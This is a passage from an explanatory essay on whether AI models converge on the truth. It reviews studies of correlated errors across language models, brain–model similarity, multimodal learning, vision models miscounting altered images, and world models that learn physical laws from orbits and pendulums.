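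Kim and colleagues also tested agreement as a substitute for truth. Developers often have one language model grade another's answers, so the researchers had various models act as judges and compared their grades with the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

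However, random guessing is a rather low standard of comparison. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make some of the wrong answers tempting, so models that have little else in common may choose the same one. The answer key may also contain errors, so two models marked wrong for the same answer could both be right. As models improve, tricky and faulty questions probably make up a larger share of their remaining errors, which might explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

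In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 language models on ten sets of test questions. Two models may agree simply because most models tend to choose the same wrong answer. To correct for this, they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely models in general are to choose particular wrong answers. After the correction, pairs still scored well above 0 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The correction relies on each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model may account for some of the agreement above chance.

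The researchers also investigated which differences between models go with more independent errors. Pairs of models scored about 0.14 whether their answers to open-ended questions were closest in meaning or furthest apart. Differences in how the models put their texts together were more informative. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together, so the researchers used compression to compare the models' writing, after allowing for how often each character code occurred. The score fell from 0.17 for the most similar pairs to 0.09 for the least similar, which means even the least similar pairs shared some errors.

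Both studies compare language models with each other, and these models learn from much of the same text. A model trained only on photographs may well make different mistakes, so its agreement with a language model should be better evidence than agreement between two language models. But agreement between image models and language models is also mostly limited to coarse structure.

### How much are three forecasts worth?

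Forecasts can also be used to study shared errors, because they can be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of "yes" on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlations between the errors of the three pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

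People average forecasts in the hope that the errors will cancel out. Suppose that n forecasters have errors with the same variance, σ², and an average correlation of ρ. Then

variance of the average error = σ² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] / n

For independent forecasters ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. A group with correlated errors therefore does as well as a smaller group of independent forecasters, whose number is

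effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The effective number for the three models is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. For three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2, it would be about 2.1. Adding more models would hardly help if they were equally correlated, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.3 here.

The error correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence of shared misconceptions than it looks. Each model's error is the difference between its forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so the errors would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. For example, if two forecasters wrote down unrelated numbers with a variance of 0.05 for events that happen half the time, the outcomes would have a variance of 0.25 and the errors a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05), or 0.83. The effective number of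 1.2 still fairly measures how little one gains by averaging the three models, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the models and how much from events that are hard to predict.

The direction of the errors is better evidence. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts still gave a result 11 points too high. Spiro also found that human forecasters on the site had shown a similar pattern of bias across topics before ChatGPT came out, and suggests that the models picked up their biases from human writing. That is plausible, but the comparison covered only five topics.

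### Agreement with the human brain

A human brain seems to provide a more independent check on a language model than a second language model does. Huh and colleagues cite the similarity between brains and neural networks as support for their hypothesis, arguing that both have to find the structure in images, text and sounds. To measure the similarity, researchers usually present the same pictures or sentences to people and to a model, and fit a linear formula that predicts brain activity from the model's numbers. They then test how well the formula predicts the brain's response to new items.

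In *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that compared models with brain activity, measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). They reasoned that if models are converging on reality and the brain also represents reality, larger and more capable models should be more like brains. They concluded that the studies broadly support this prediction. But in one study, by Lin and colleagues, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed once the researchers allowed for the longer lists of numbers those models use to represent their input. In another, models trained on 100 million words were nearly as brain-like as models trained on billions.

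The argument also depends on the assumption that the brain represents reality accurately. And a language model is not independent of human brains, since people wrote most of the text it was trained on.

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of the image model DINOv3 from scratch on ten million pictures each, changing only the type of picture. One copy learned from ordinary photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like during training. The satellite and cell models partly matched the brain areas that handle the early stages of vision, which suggests that some simple visual features are useful for almost any picture. But the model trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain best in most of the regions compared.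 Satellite and microscope images also record the real world, but not as people normally see it, so a model's likeness to the brain seems to depend partly on how close its training pictures are to human visual experience.

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that brains and models become alike where they face similar constraints. They also argue that current models have a human-centred Umwelt, because people took the training pictures, chose the categories and based some features of the networks on human vision. If there were one best representation of the world, departures from it should look like random errors, but the differences between species are systematic and useful. For example, a mantis shrimp has sixteen types of light receptor, and a bee sees ultraviolet light but not red.

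Bosch and colleagues favour a pragmatist view, in which a bat's model of the world is no more correct in any absolute sense than a bee's. One can accept their evidence without accepting this view. A bee that sees ultraviolet markings on a flower and a person who sees its red petals can both be right, because they see different properties of the flower. So two representations can disagree without either being wrong, and agreement would not show that both are right.

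Some evidence comes from a second species. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Cichy and colleagues in which human and macaque brains responded in partly similar ways to 92 pictures of objects. But macaques are close relatives of humans, and their eyes are much like ours.

More distant species would provide a better test. Bosch and colleagues accept that all animals may share certain basic features. Echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers can each reveal a solid obstacle, such as a wall, but they supply such different information that they are unlikely to produce the same error about it. If a model trained on the echoes that bats hear agreed with an image model about which objects are solid, that would be better evidence of accuracy than another similarity to the human brain.

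## Does adding images and sound correct what text gets wrong?

Someone who knows church bells only from books might think they are golden, because stories and carols often describe them that way. A few photographs would correct the mistake, since most bells are bronze, which turns brown or green with age. A model trained only on text could make the same mistake. Adding photographs to its training could correct this, but only if retaining the bells' color helps the model do its training task, and if the model then uses that information when answering questions about bells.

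### What a bell's picture, sound and name share

Suppose a model receives a photograph of a bell, a recording of one stroke, and the bell's name in the tower's records, "the tenor". The photograph shows the bell's shape and size. The recording gives its pitch, which is usually lower for larger bells. Ringers call the heaviest bell in a set the tenor, so the name is also a clue to size. The picture, the sound and the name all depend on the bell's size, even though nobody has told the model anything about size.

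Researchers call a hidden fact "identifiable" if unlimited data of the right kind would be enough to recover it. With a single kind of recording this is generally impossible, unless the recording combines the hidden facts in a very simple way, because many different sets of facts could have produced the same data. Pairs of recordings make it easier. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that contrastive training can recover what the two recordings in each pair share. With enough data, such training behaves much as if it minimised

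loss = average distance between the two lists of a pair − spread of the lists

To bring the lists for the photograph and the sound together, the model has to base them on facts that both recordings contain. It has to leave out the metal's green color, which a microphone can't record. The spread keeps the lists for different bells apart. Without it, the model could make the distance zero by giving every input the same numbers, like the empty model in the discussion of the four tests.

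The theorem guarantees that the model recovers the shared facts as a group, but not that it represents each one separately. Suppose the photograph and the sound both depend on the bell's size and how badly it is cracked, with values of 1.2 and 0.4 on some scale. The model might represent them by their sum and difference, 1.6 and 0.8. Both facts can still be recovered, since (1.6 + 0.8)/2 gives the size and (1.6 − 0.8)/2 gives the crack, but neither number alone measures either one. The theorem proves that a rule for converting the model's numbers back into the facts exists, but it doesn't provide the rule.

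The proof also needs strong assumptions. Each recording must preserve all the hidden facts that go into it, those facts must vary continuously, as size does, and the shared ones must have exactly the same value in both recordings. The developers must also know, or be able to estimate, how many shared facts there are. The theorem doesn't strictly cover text, because names don't vary continuously. A caption attached to the wrong bell also breaks the assumption that the shared facts match.

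Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, extend the result to any number of recordings, each covering only some of the facts. Their example is a patient whose X-ray shows a broken bone, whose MRI scan shows damage to nearby tissue and whose blood sample shows an infection. For the bell, the photograph and the sound share the size and the crack, while the photograph and a written description might share the size and the colour. All three share only the size. A model that kept only what all three share would lose the crack and the colour, so adding a modality could make it retain fewer facts. Yao and colleagues avoid this by matching every subset of the recordings as well as the whole set. They also show that a fact found in only one recording can be recoverable if it is independent of the other facts.

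A successor, *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026), also recovers what each subset of modalities shares. It assumes that no fact specific to one modality causes a fact specific to another. This assumption fails whenever people name something after its sound. If ringers call a bell "Old Grumbler" because of its ugly tone, a fact found only in the recording has caused a name found only in the text.

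None of these theorems guarantees that what the recordings share is typical of the world. If a parish website shows only freshly polished bells and its captions call them gleaming, the images and captions share the gleam, and training will recover it even if most bells are dull.

### What matching discards

Daunhawer and colleagues tested their theorem on computer-drawn scenes, each showing a coloured object, such as a cow or a teapot, against a coloured background, under a coloured spotlight. A sentence described the object's shape, rough position and colour. The colour names came from a palette that varied at random, so the same shade could have different names.

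The model kept the object's shape and position well when its lists had at least three or four numbers. With longer lists, it also kept the object's colour. But it mostly discarded the object's rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour, however long the lists were. All of these affected the picture, but no sentence mentioned them, so keeping them would not have helped the model match pictures with sentences.

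CLIP has the same limitation, and learning to match images with captions can also teach such a model something false. If captions call bells golden whatever their colour, the model may learn to match a green bell with the word "golden".

### Training with and without pictures

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 English words with those of four language models. For example, both rated how much people experience a flower by smelling it. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from pictures. All four models' ratings were closer to people's on qualities such as pleasantness than on the senses, and they matched people's poorly on bodily movement.

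The researchers measured, in standard deviations, how much less a model agreed with individual people than people agreed with one another. For sight, the gap was 1.44 for GPT-3.5 and −0.47 for GPT-4, so GPT-4 agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. For hearing, the gap shrank only from 1.49 for GPT-3.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4. GPT-4 was trained on images but not on sound, so this looks like evidence that a model needs data from each sense.

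The results for taste make this explanation doubtful. The gap for taste fell from 2.79 to 0.05, the largest improvement for any sense, although GPT-4 was not trained on tastes and people's ratings of taste barely correlated with their ratings of sight. Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4. Between the Google models, the gap for sight shrank only from 2.10 to 1.79, while the gap for hearing grew.

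Some of the study's results suggest that adding pictures helped. When the researchers correlated the models' ratings with people's average ratings, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 more for qualities more closely related to sight. This relation explained 70 per cent of the variation in improvement for the GPT models and 26 per cent for the Google models. But the models in each pair differed in much more than pictures, and the companies have not published enough about the training to separate the causes. The study is good evidence that older text-only models rated the senses differently from people, but weak evidence that adding pictures corrected this.

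A fairer comparison uses models trained from scratch that differ only in their training data. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of visual data. The model trained on text and raw video without captions predicted new web text at least as well as the text-only model. Adding captioned images instead made predictions slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to the unusual language of captions. All the models trained with visual data were slightly worse than the text-only model at predicting a collection of notes that was less like the training text.

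The visual benefits were clearer. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of other material answered such questions better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. This was true whether the other material was text, captioned images or unlabelled video. Video helped most when the task was to predict what a robot would see after moving. However, the models' default image encoder, SigLIP 2, had learned from captions, so these gains still depended partly on language.

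Tong and colleagues show that a model can learn from pictures without getting much worse at text, but predicting web text is a poor test of whether pictures correct what a model learns from text. If most writers call bells golden, learning from video that they are brown won't help a model predict the next word, and may make its predictions worse. Testing for correction would require asking a model trained on text and pictures, and another trained on text alone, what colour bells are. The same comparison would work for sound, with one model trained on text and recordings of bells and the other on text alone.

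### When the pictures come late

A model that learns something from pictures in one task may be unable to use it in another. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a follow-up from Meta and the University of Oxford, tested this with computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. The models learned to answer questions about pictures and to produce pictures from descriptions. The researchers removed one concept, such as yellow, from one task and kept it in the other.

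A model that had learned to draw yellow objects was no better at answering questions about yellow than a model that had never encountered it. Knowledge of colours and shapes didn't transfer from answering questions to drawing either. Knowledge of size, number and position transferred somewhat better, and models that had learned them by answering questions could partly use them in drawing.

When the researchers later added the missing colour or shape to the questions, models that had already drawn it were much quicker to learn the answers, and their average accuracy during this extra training was 13 to 27 percentage points higher. Drawing yellow had taught the models something useful about it, but they needed further training to connect this to the questions. In the same way, a model might learn the colour of bells from video and still call them golden when it writes.

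The order of training also affects how much a model relies on images. Many multimodal models start as language models and are trained on images later. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested the effect by taking models trained on between zero and 800 billion tokens of text and training each on the same further 200 billion tokens, half of them visual. The longer a model had trained on text alone, the less weight it put on the picture when it produced a caption, and the weaker the signals were in the part of the network that handles images. The paper calls this "vision laziness" and suggests that a strong language model can often guess the answer from the words around a picture.

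A model that attends less to a picture may still use it, since an efficient model might need less attention. In a related experiment, models did worse on most visual tests the later pictures were added to their training. But total training was fixed at a trillion tokens, so the model that started on pictures last received only a fifth as much visual data as the one that had them from the beginning, which could explain much of its poor performance. The attention measurements don't have this problem, because every model in them received the same amount of visual data.

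### Dogs with five legs

A more direct test is to show a model a picture that contradicts what it has learned. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a puma a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. Their average accuracy fell to 17 per cent on the altered pictures, and to 2 per cent on questions about animals' legs. About three-quarters of their answers about the altered pictures would have been right for the unaltered versions.

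Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image encoders, and it identified the number of legs with 95 per cent accuracy. The encoders' output therefore contained information about the extra leg, but the later stages of the models did not use it.

Newer models have the same weakness. On the altered counting pictures in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 was right 15 per cent of the time and gave the usual answer 85 per cent of the time. On the unaltered pictures, it was right 93 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 20 per cent on the altered pictures and 84 per cent on the unaltered ones. The effect varies a lot by subject. On industrial pictures, GPT-5 did better on the altered versions (85 per cent) than on the originals (73 per cent).

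*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Each question had four possible answers. The models' average score fell from 91.6 per cent on ordinary pictures to 49.5 per cent on altered ones, where people scored 97.5 per cent. In 77 per cent of their errors, the models gave the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9 per cent, but only 47.5 per cent on altered ones, while Google's open model Gemma 4 31B reached 64.6 per cent. Models were much more likely to miss a removed leg than an added one.

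Most of these scores come from models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. In the four models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested with it on, accuracy rose by about four points. The newest models do very well on ordinary visual questions. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon scored 94.0 per cent on Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 93.6. But Sonnet 5's results show that a high score on ordinary questions is a poor predictor of accuracy on altered pictures. *CounterCount* includes neither Gemini 4 Neon nor GPT-6.2 Sol, and its newest closed models are Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

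In these tests, a single picture conflicts with what a model has learned from both text and other pictures, so the errors don't show that text overrides vision. Vo and colleagues trace the bias to the text the models learned from, and found that writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by another two to six points. But when Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in their questions, the results hardly changed. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted improved accuracy by 4.3 points. Apparently, recognising the animal from either its name or its shape is enough to trigger the bias. The models have also learned from many photographs of dogs, nearly all with four legs.

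What the model has learned is also true, since dogs do have four legs, and relying on it can be sensible. Suppose that one dog photograph in 10,000 shows five legs. Suppose also that a model counts correctly 99 per cent of the time, and that when it miscounts a four-legged dog, it always takes the tail for a fifth leg. If it counts five, the probability that there really are five is

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.01

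The model should answer "four", and will be right 99 times in 100. But if it knows that half the pictures are altered, the same calculation gives 0.99, so it should trust its count. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were digitally altered and to count only what they saw. Average accuracy rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8 per cent. Even if "some" meant fewer than half, a model that weighed the evidence sensibly should have changed its answers far more often.

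Examples may work better than instructions. Vo and colleagues found that showing models a few altered animals in the prompt did not help, but *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that examples in the prompt can help. Google's Gemini generated both the ordinary and the altered pictures for that study, so the models could not tell them apart just from the traces an image generator leaves.

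### Which errors can a second modality correct?

Photographs are most likely to correct text about things that are plainly visible and that writers get wrong for reasons of their own. Writers call bells golden because it sounds festive, but that doesn't affect the color a camera records, so the camera's errors are more independent of theirs. Photographs also include details that writers leave out as too obvious to mention. Sound can supply information missing from both a bell's name and its photograph. Two bells of the same height can ring different notes if one has thicker walls, and a model trained on recordings of both would have evidence of a difference that isn't visible in the photographs.

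Photographs and sound can do little to correct a wrong casting date unless the date is legible on the bell. The bell's shape and pitch don't give the exact year, so if the records are wrong by a century, a model trained on all three kinds of data will probably repeat the mistake. Adding pictures could even make the date look better supported, because fifty photographs may have captions with the same wrong year, all copied from one guidebook.

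Exceptions are even harder to correct, because text and photographs both teach a model that dogs have four legs, and more of either will mostly teach it the same thing. To get a rare three-legged dog right, the model has to rely on the picture it is given instead of the usual pattern. Larger models tended to do better at this within most of the model families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, but the best of the 16 models still got more than a third of the altered pictures wrong.

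Synthetic captions can turn this kind of mistake into training data. Tong and colleagues found that models gave better answers after training on captions rewritten by a model, so developers have a good reason to use them. But if the captioning model describes a photograph of a three-legged dog as "a dog standing on four legs", the next model is trained to match the photograph with a false description, which rewards it for overlooking the missing leg.

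## Do models recover what lies behind the recordings?

A model could count every dog's legs correctly and predict every recording well without representing the objects and laws that produced the recordings. In the classic example from astronomy, Tycho Brahe recorded where Mars appeared in the sky, and Johannes Kepler later worked out those positions from an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton then explained the ellipse by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that Kepler understood the orbits better than Brahe did because he could derive Brahe's tables from a model with only a few adjustable numbers, such as an orbit's period and how elongated it is.

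You can predict where Mars will be next year either by continuing its ellipse or by using Newton's law to compute the gravitational force on it. In a planetary system where two large planets pass close to each other, only the second method works, because each planet pulls the other off its ellipse.

### Two laws for one orbit

Even perfect prediction may not reveal which law is at work. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare two laws for an object that circles a fixed centre at a distance r. One is gravity and the other is the law of an ideal spring:

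gravity: inward acceleration = 1 / r²

spring: inward acceleration = r

At a distance of 1, both accelerations are 1. An object that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle at the same speed under either law, so no one could tell which law applied, even from an endless recording without errors.

Now suppose someone holds the object still at a distance of 2 and lets go. Its acceleration is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring law, so after 0.4 units of time its distance is 1.98 under gravity and 1.84 under the spring law. If the instrument has a typical error of 0.1, measuring one such release leaves about a one-in-four chance of picking the wrong law. Averaging nine releases cuts that chance to about 2 per cent. With recordings of the circle alone, the chance would still be one in two even after nine thousand more of them.

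What a model can learn about a law therefore depends on which situations the recordings cover. The recordings don't have to come from experiments. Recordings of elongated orbits would also tell these two laws apart, because a spring pulls towards the middle of the ellipse, while gravity pulls towards a focus, which lies off to one side.

### A model trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems with many elongated orbits. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems it had not encountered. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from guessing that the planet had not moved.

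The researchers then tested what the model had learned by teaching it something new. If it already represented masses and distances, it should need only a few examples to learn the force between a planet and its sun, which is a simple function of them:

force ∝ m₁ × m₂ / r²

They trained the model a little further on the correct forces at 1 per cent of the positions in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's answers. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

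force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which does not involve distance at all. Neither did two of the others.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so it may be impossible for a model to work out the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by revealing the force at two moments in each test orbit, after which only the distance changes. They also tested a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. It learned well from the same examples, and the search then found Newton's law all five times.

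Their results for the board game Othello suggest why good prediction was not enough. Models trained to predict moves almost always chose legal ones. When the researchers trained these models further to reproduce the board, the models often got it wrong, but their incorrect boards allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Training a model to predict the next move rewards it only for representing the board information needed for that prediction.

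The researchers also gave three leading language models of 2025 a planet's whole path and the strength of the force at 10 of 450 moments, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other moments were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training data, but a model can learn a law and still fail to recognise where it applies. However, the test covered only five solar systems, and today's models are much stronger.

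### Kepler's model or Newton's?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the model's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own list of numbers, which started out random. At the start of training, neighbouring bins therefore had lists no more alike than those of distant bins. Even after training, the lists gave only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Without the planet's distance from the sun, a model can't compute the force on the planet.

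Liu and colleagues trained new models on exact coordinates. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off, so they added noise during training to make the models correct such errors. They then used linear formulas to estimate physical quantities from the models' internal numbers, and scored the fit on a scale where 1 is perfect. When a model could use the last 100 positions, the score was 0.998 for the dimensions of the elliptical orbit but only about 0.9 for the force. When it could use only the last two positions, the score was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the dimensions of the orbit.

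Two positions are enough for Newton's method because

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

If a planet has moved from 10 to 9 along a line, coasting would take it to 8, and the force accounts for any difference from 8.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that ordinary networks cannot represent forces. But the researchers got the Newtonian model by imposing a restriction they knew matched Newton's laws, and the restriction made long forecasts worse because the Newtonian model was more sensitive to noise. A developer who cared only about prediction would have kept the model that fitted ellipses. All the orbits were also around a star of the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Recovering the force from the model in this case does not show that the model could find it near a heavier star.

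The ellipse also describes real features of the orbit, its size and orientation, which no single observation contains. So the model with the longer memory recovered something behind the recordings, though less than Newton did.

### Pendulums on film

With video, a model has to find the moving object before it can predict the motion. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained small models on simulated films of pendulums and springs. From two images, each model had to forecast the next 400 steps, or 20 seconds. One type repeatedly predicted the features of the next image from its own previous predictions. The other worked out the position and velocity once, then moved the object forward with an equation whose details it had learned:

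acceleration = −(slope of the energy curve) − damping × velocity

For a simple pendulum, the typical error in the angle was about 50 degrees for the model that predicted images and 13 degrees for the one with the equation. For a pendulum slowed by friction, the errors were 65 and 3 degrees.

Both types of model were trained to predict one step ahead and were given the correct positions and velocities during training. Learning to predict the next image was evidently not enough to keep the motion right for 20 seconds. A large error doesn't necessarily mean that the motion looked absurd. A forecast pendulum that swings 5 per cent too slowly will be on the opposite side from the real one after ten full swings. Much of the more accurate model's advantage came from the form of its equation, which people had supplied. A film of one pendulum is too simple to show how well the output of large video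 generators follows physical laws.

Christou and colleagues warn that a model can get better at estimating a physical quantity without making better long forecasts, just as an image encoder can register a fifth leg that the model then leaves out of its count. But when they trained an orbit model to estimate angular momentum as well as predict positions, its forecasts improved, even though it did not use those estimates to make them.

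Similarity to a good model does not guarantee skill either. Li and colleagues measured how closely other world models resembled the one that planned best overall, which reached the goal of a simulated maze in every trial. The three most similar models, built on larger versions of the same image network, reached it in only 72 to 74 per cent of trials. The least similar, built on ResNet, reached it in 76 per cent, and one built on SigLIP reached it in every trial.

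### Turning the camera

The invariance test has a literal form, which is to move the camera and check whether the representation of the object stays the same. A circular orbit viewed at a slant looks like an ellipse:

apparent height = true height × cos(tilt)

A planet's orbit is the same from every viewpoint, but it looks different. A circular orbit tilted 60 degrees from face-on looks half as tall as it is wide, and a planet that moves clockwise when seen from one side moves anticlockwise when seen from the other.

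If a model receives coordinates, its developers can guarantee this kind of invariance. Christou and colleagues did so with an addition to their orbit model. The addition describes each pair of bodies by their squared distance, their squared relative movement and the inner product of the arrows for relative position and relative movement. Suppose a planet is at (3, 4) from its star and moves by (1, 0). The three numbers are 25, 1 and 3. After a quarter turn of the whole system, the planet is at (−4, 3) and moves by (0, 1), but the three numbers are the same. The addition uses them to weight the arrows between the bodies, so the movement it computes turns with the system. Researchers call such a quantity "equivariant". The addition improved the model's forecasts.

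There is no such guarantee for photographs. Moving a camera around a mug brings the handle into view and hides the far side, so one cannot convert the first picture into the second without knowing the mug's shape. A vision model has to learn either that shape or to ignore the angle. Daunhawer and colleagues' model mostly ignored the angle, so nobody could tell from its representation which way a cow was facing.

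A fair test of a vision model must check whether the model represents photographs of one mug from different angles more similarly than photographs of two similar mugs from the same angle. It must also check whether one can still read the mug's shape from the representation.

### Fifty-nine models of matter

Models used in chemistry and biology often take in data about atoms or molecules instead of the photographs and captions given to an ordinary multimodal model. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models. Some receive the three-dimensional positions of atoms and predict energies and forces. Others receive a molecule as a string of characters (ethanol is "CCO"), a protein as a sequence of amino acids, or a protein's folded structure. The comparison also included general language models,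 which received the character strings.

They put up to 50,000 structures from each collection of molecules or materials through the models and saved the list of numbers from each model's last internal layer. Their main score counts only pairs of structures that are among each other's 25 nearest neighbours in both models, and weights each pair by how similar the two structures are:

agreement(A, B) = sum of (similarity in A × similarity in B) over the shared neighbours

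score = agreement(A, B) / √(agreement(A, A) × agreement(B, B))

The similarities are measured relative to each model's average, and a score of 1 means complete agreement. Models that received atomic positions agreed strongly with one another. They agreed less with models that received character strings, but those scores were still higher than the best that Huh and colleagues had found between image and language models. Agreement between the two kinds of molecular model was easier because the test molecules were small and close to their most stable shapes, so a string that lists the bonds contains most of the relevant information.

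Edamadaka and colleagues tested whether better models agree more by measuring each model's error in predicting the energies of 1,000 materials. Models with smaller errors were more similar to the most accurate one, UMA Medium. For small molecules, the better models were also more similar to Orb V3. The exception was MACE-OFF, which made accurate predictions for these molecules but only weakly resembled the other good models. It also did worse than Orb V3 on a more varied test, so its weak resemblance may have been a sign that what it had learned would not carry over to other molecules.

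Part of the trend could instead come from shared training data. UMA Medium was trained on the collection that supplied the 1,000 materials. Other models trained on that collection would tend both to predict it well and to resemble UMA Medium. The study found that models of different designs trained on the same data were more alike than models of one design trained on different data.

The researchers then tried structures unlike the training data. Most of the models that work with atomic positions had learned from materials, such as crystals, and now received large molecules. To compare what the models knew, the researchers took each structure's nearest neighbour in one model and found its rank among the neighbours in the other:

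imbalance = 2 × average rank / number of structures

Among 1,000 structures, the rank expected by chance is about 500, which gives a figure of 1, while a rank of 5 gives 0.01. A low figure in both directions means that the models contain nearly the same information. On familiar materials, weak models had high figures, so each was wrong in a different way. On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models predicted badly but had low figures. Their representations had collapsed into similar ones that lacked the information needed to predict the energies. The similarity between models on these molecules depended more on their design than on their training data.

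These real models show the same problem as the imaginary model that gives every input the same numbers. Their representations were more alike for unfamiliar molecules than for familiar ones on a measure of all the distances, though less alike on the score based on shared neighbours.

### Simulations in place of descriptions

Scientific data depend less on human senses than captions and colour photographs do. A creature with no eyes could still use the distance between two atoms, for example. Independence from the angle of view is also easier to achieve with scientific data. Turning a molecule doesn't change its energy, and some of the models have this rule built in. One version of Orb V3 learned the rule approximately, through an extra penalty during training, and its representations closely matched those of models with the rule built in. A version trained without the penalty matched them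 only weakly, but the two versions also compute forces differently, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

The models kept different amounts of information about orientation. Edamadaka and colleagues estimated how many independent numbers it takes to describe each model's representations. Invariant models needed the fewest, and equivariant models needed more because they retain the structure's orientation, which is needed to work out the direction of a force.

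But most of the energies in the training data come from density functional theory, a family of approximate methods for calculating how electrons behave, rather than from measurements. Most of the models that predict energies learned from two versions of one approximation, PBE. The two versions have different baselines because of how they calculate energy, not because of the material. To compare the models, the researchers first had to subtract the part of the energy that depends only on how many atoms of each element are present. If PBE gets some kind of material wrong, models trained on it will learn the same error and their predictions will agree, so only a laboratory measurement or a better calculation could reveal the mistake.

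The protein models are more plausibly independent, because biologists determine a protein's sequence and its folded structure by different methods. Models of the two agreed almost twice as strongly as the best pairs across modalities for small molecules, though some of the models had learned from both kinds of data, which weakens the evidence. Agreement between a model trained only on sequences and one trained only on measured structures is still less likely to come from a shared human habit than agreement between models of photographs and models of captions. Scientific data make models more objective mainly by removing the peculiarities of human senses. They do much less to make the models independent when all the data come from one method of calculation.

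### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of whether AI can find what lies behind the evidence. Developers would train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915 (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, 2026). "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, referring to artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

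The problem resembles Yuan and Liu's choice between two laws. Newton's law and general relativity give the same predictions for almost everything astronomers had observed by 1911. The best-known exception was Mercury, whose elliptical orbit turned about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than Newton's law allowed. A curve-fitter could just add a small correction for Mercury, but Einstein changed the account of space and time. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes the move from Newtonian to relativistic mechanics as replacing one invariance with another, that is, changing which differences between observers leave the laws the same.

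*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that some discoveries take more than generalising from cases and deducing consequences, because they change which explanations are possible. It cites Zahavy's *LLMs Can't Jump*, which makes a similar argument about general relativity. A language model that passed Hassabis's test would be a counterexample to Zahavy's title, and it would have reached a description of gravity less tied to any observer than the ones in its training data.

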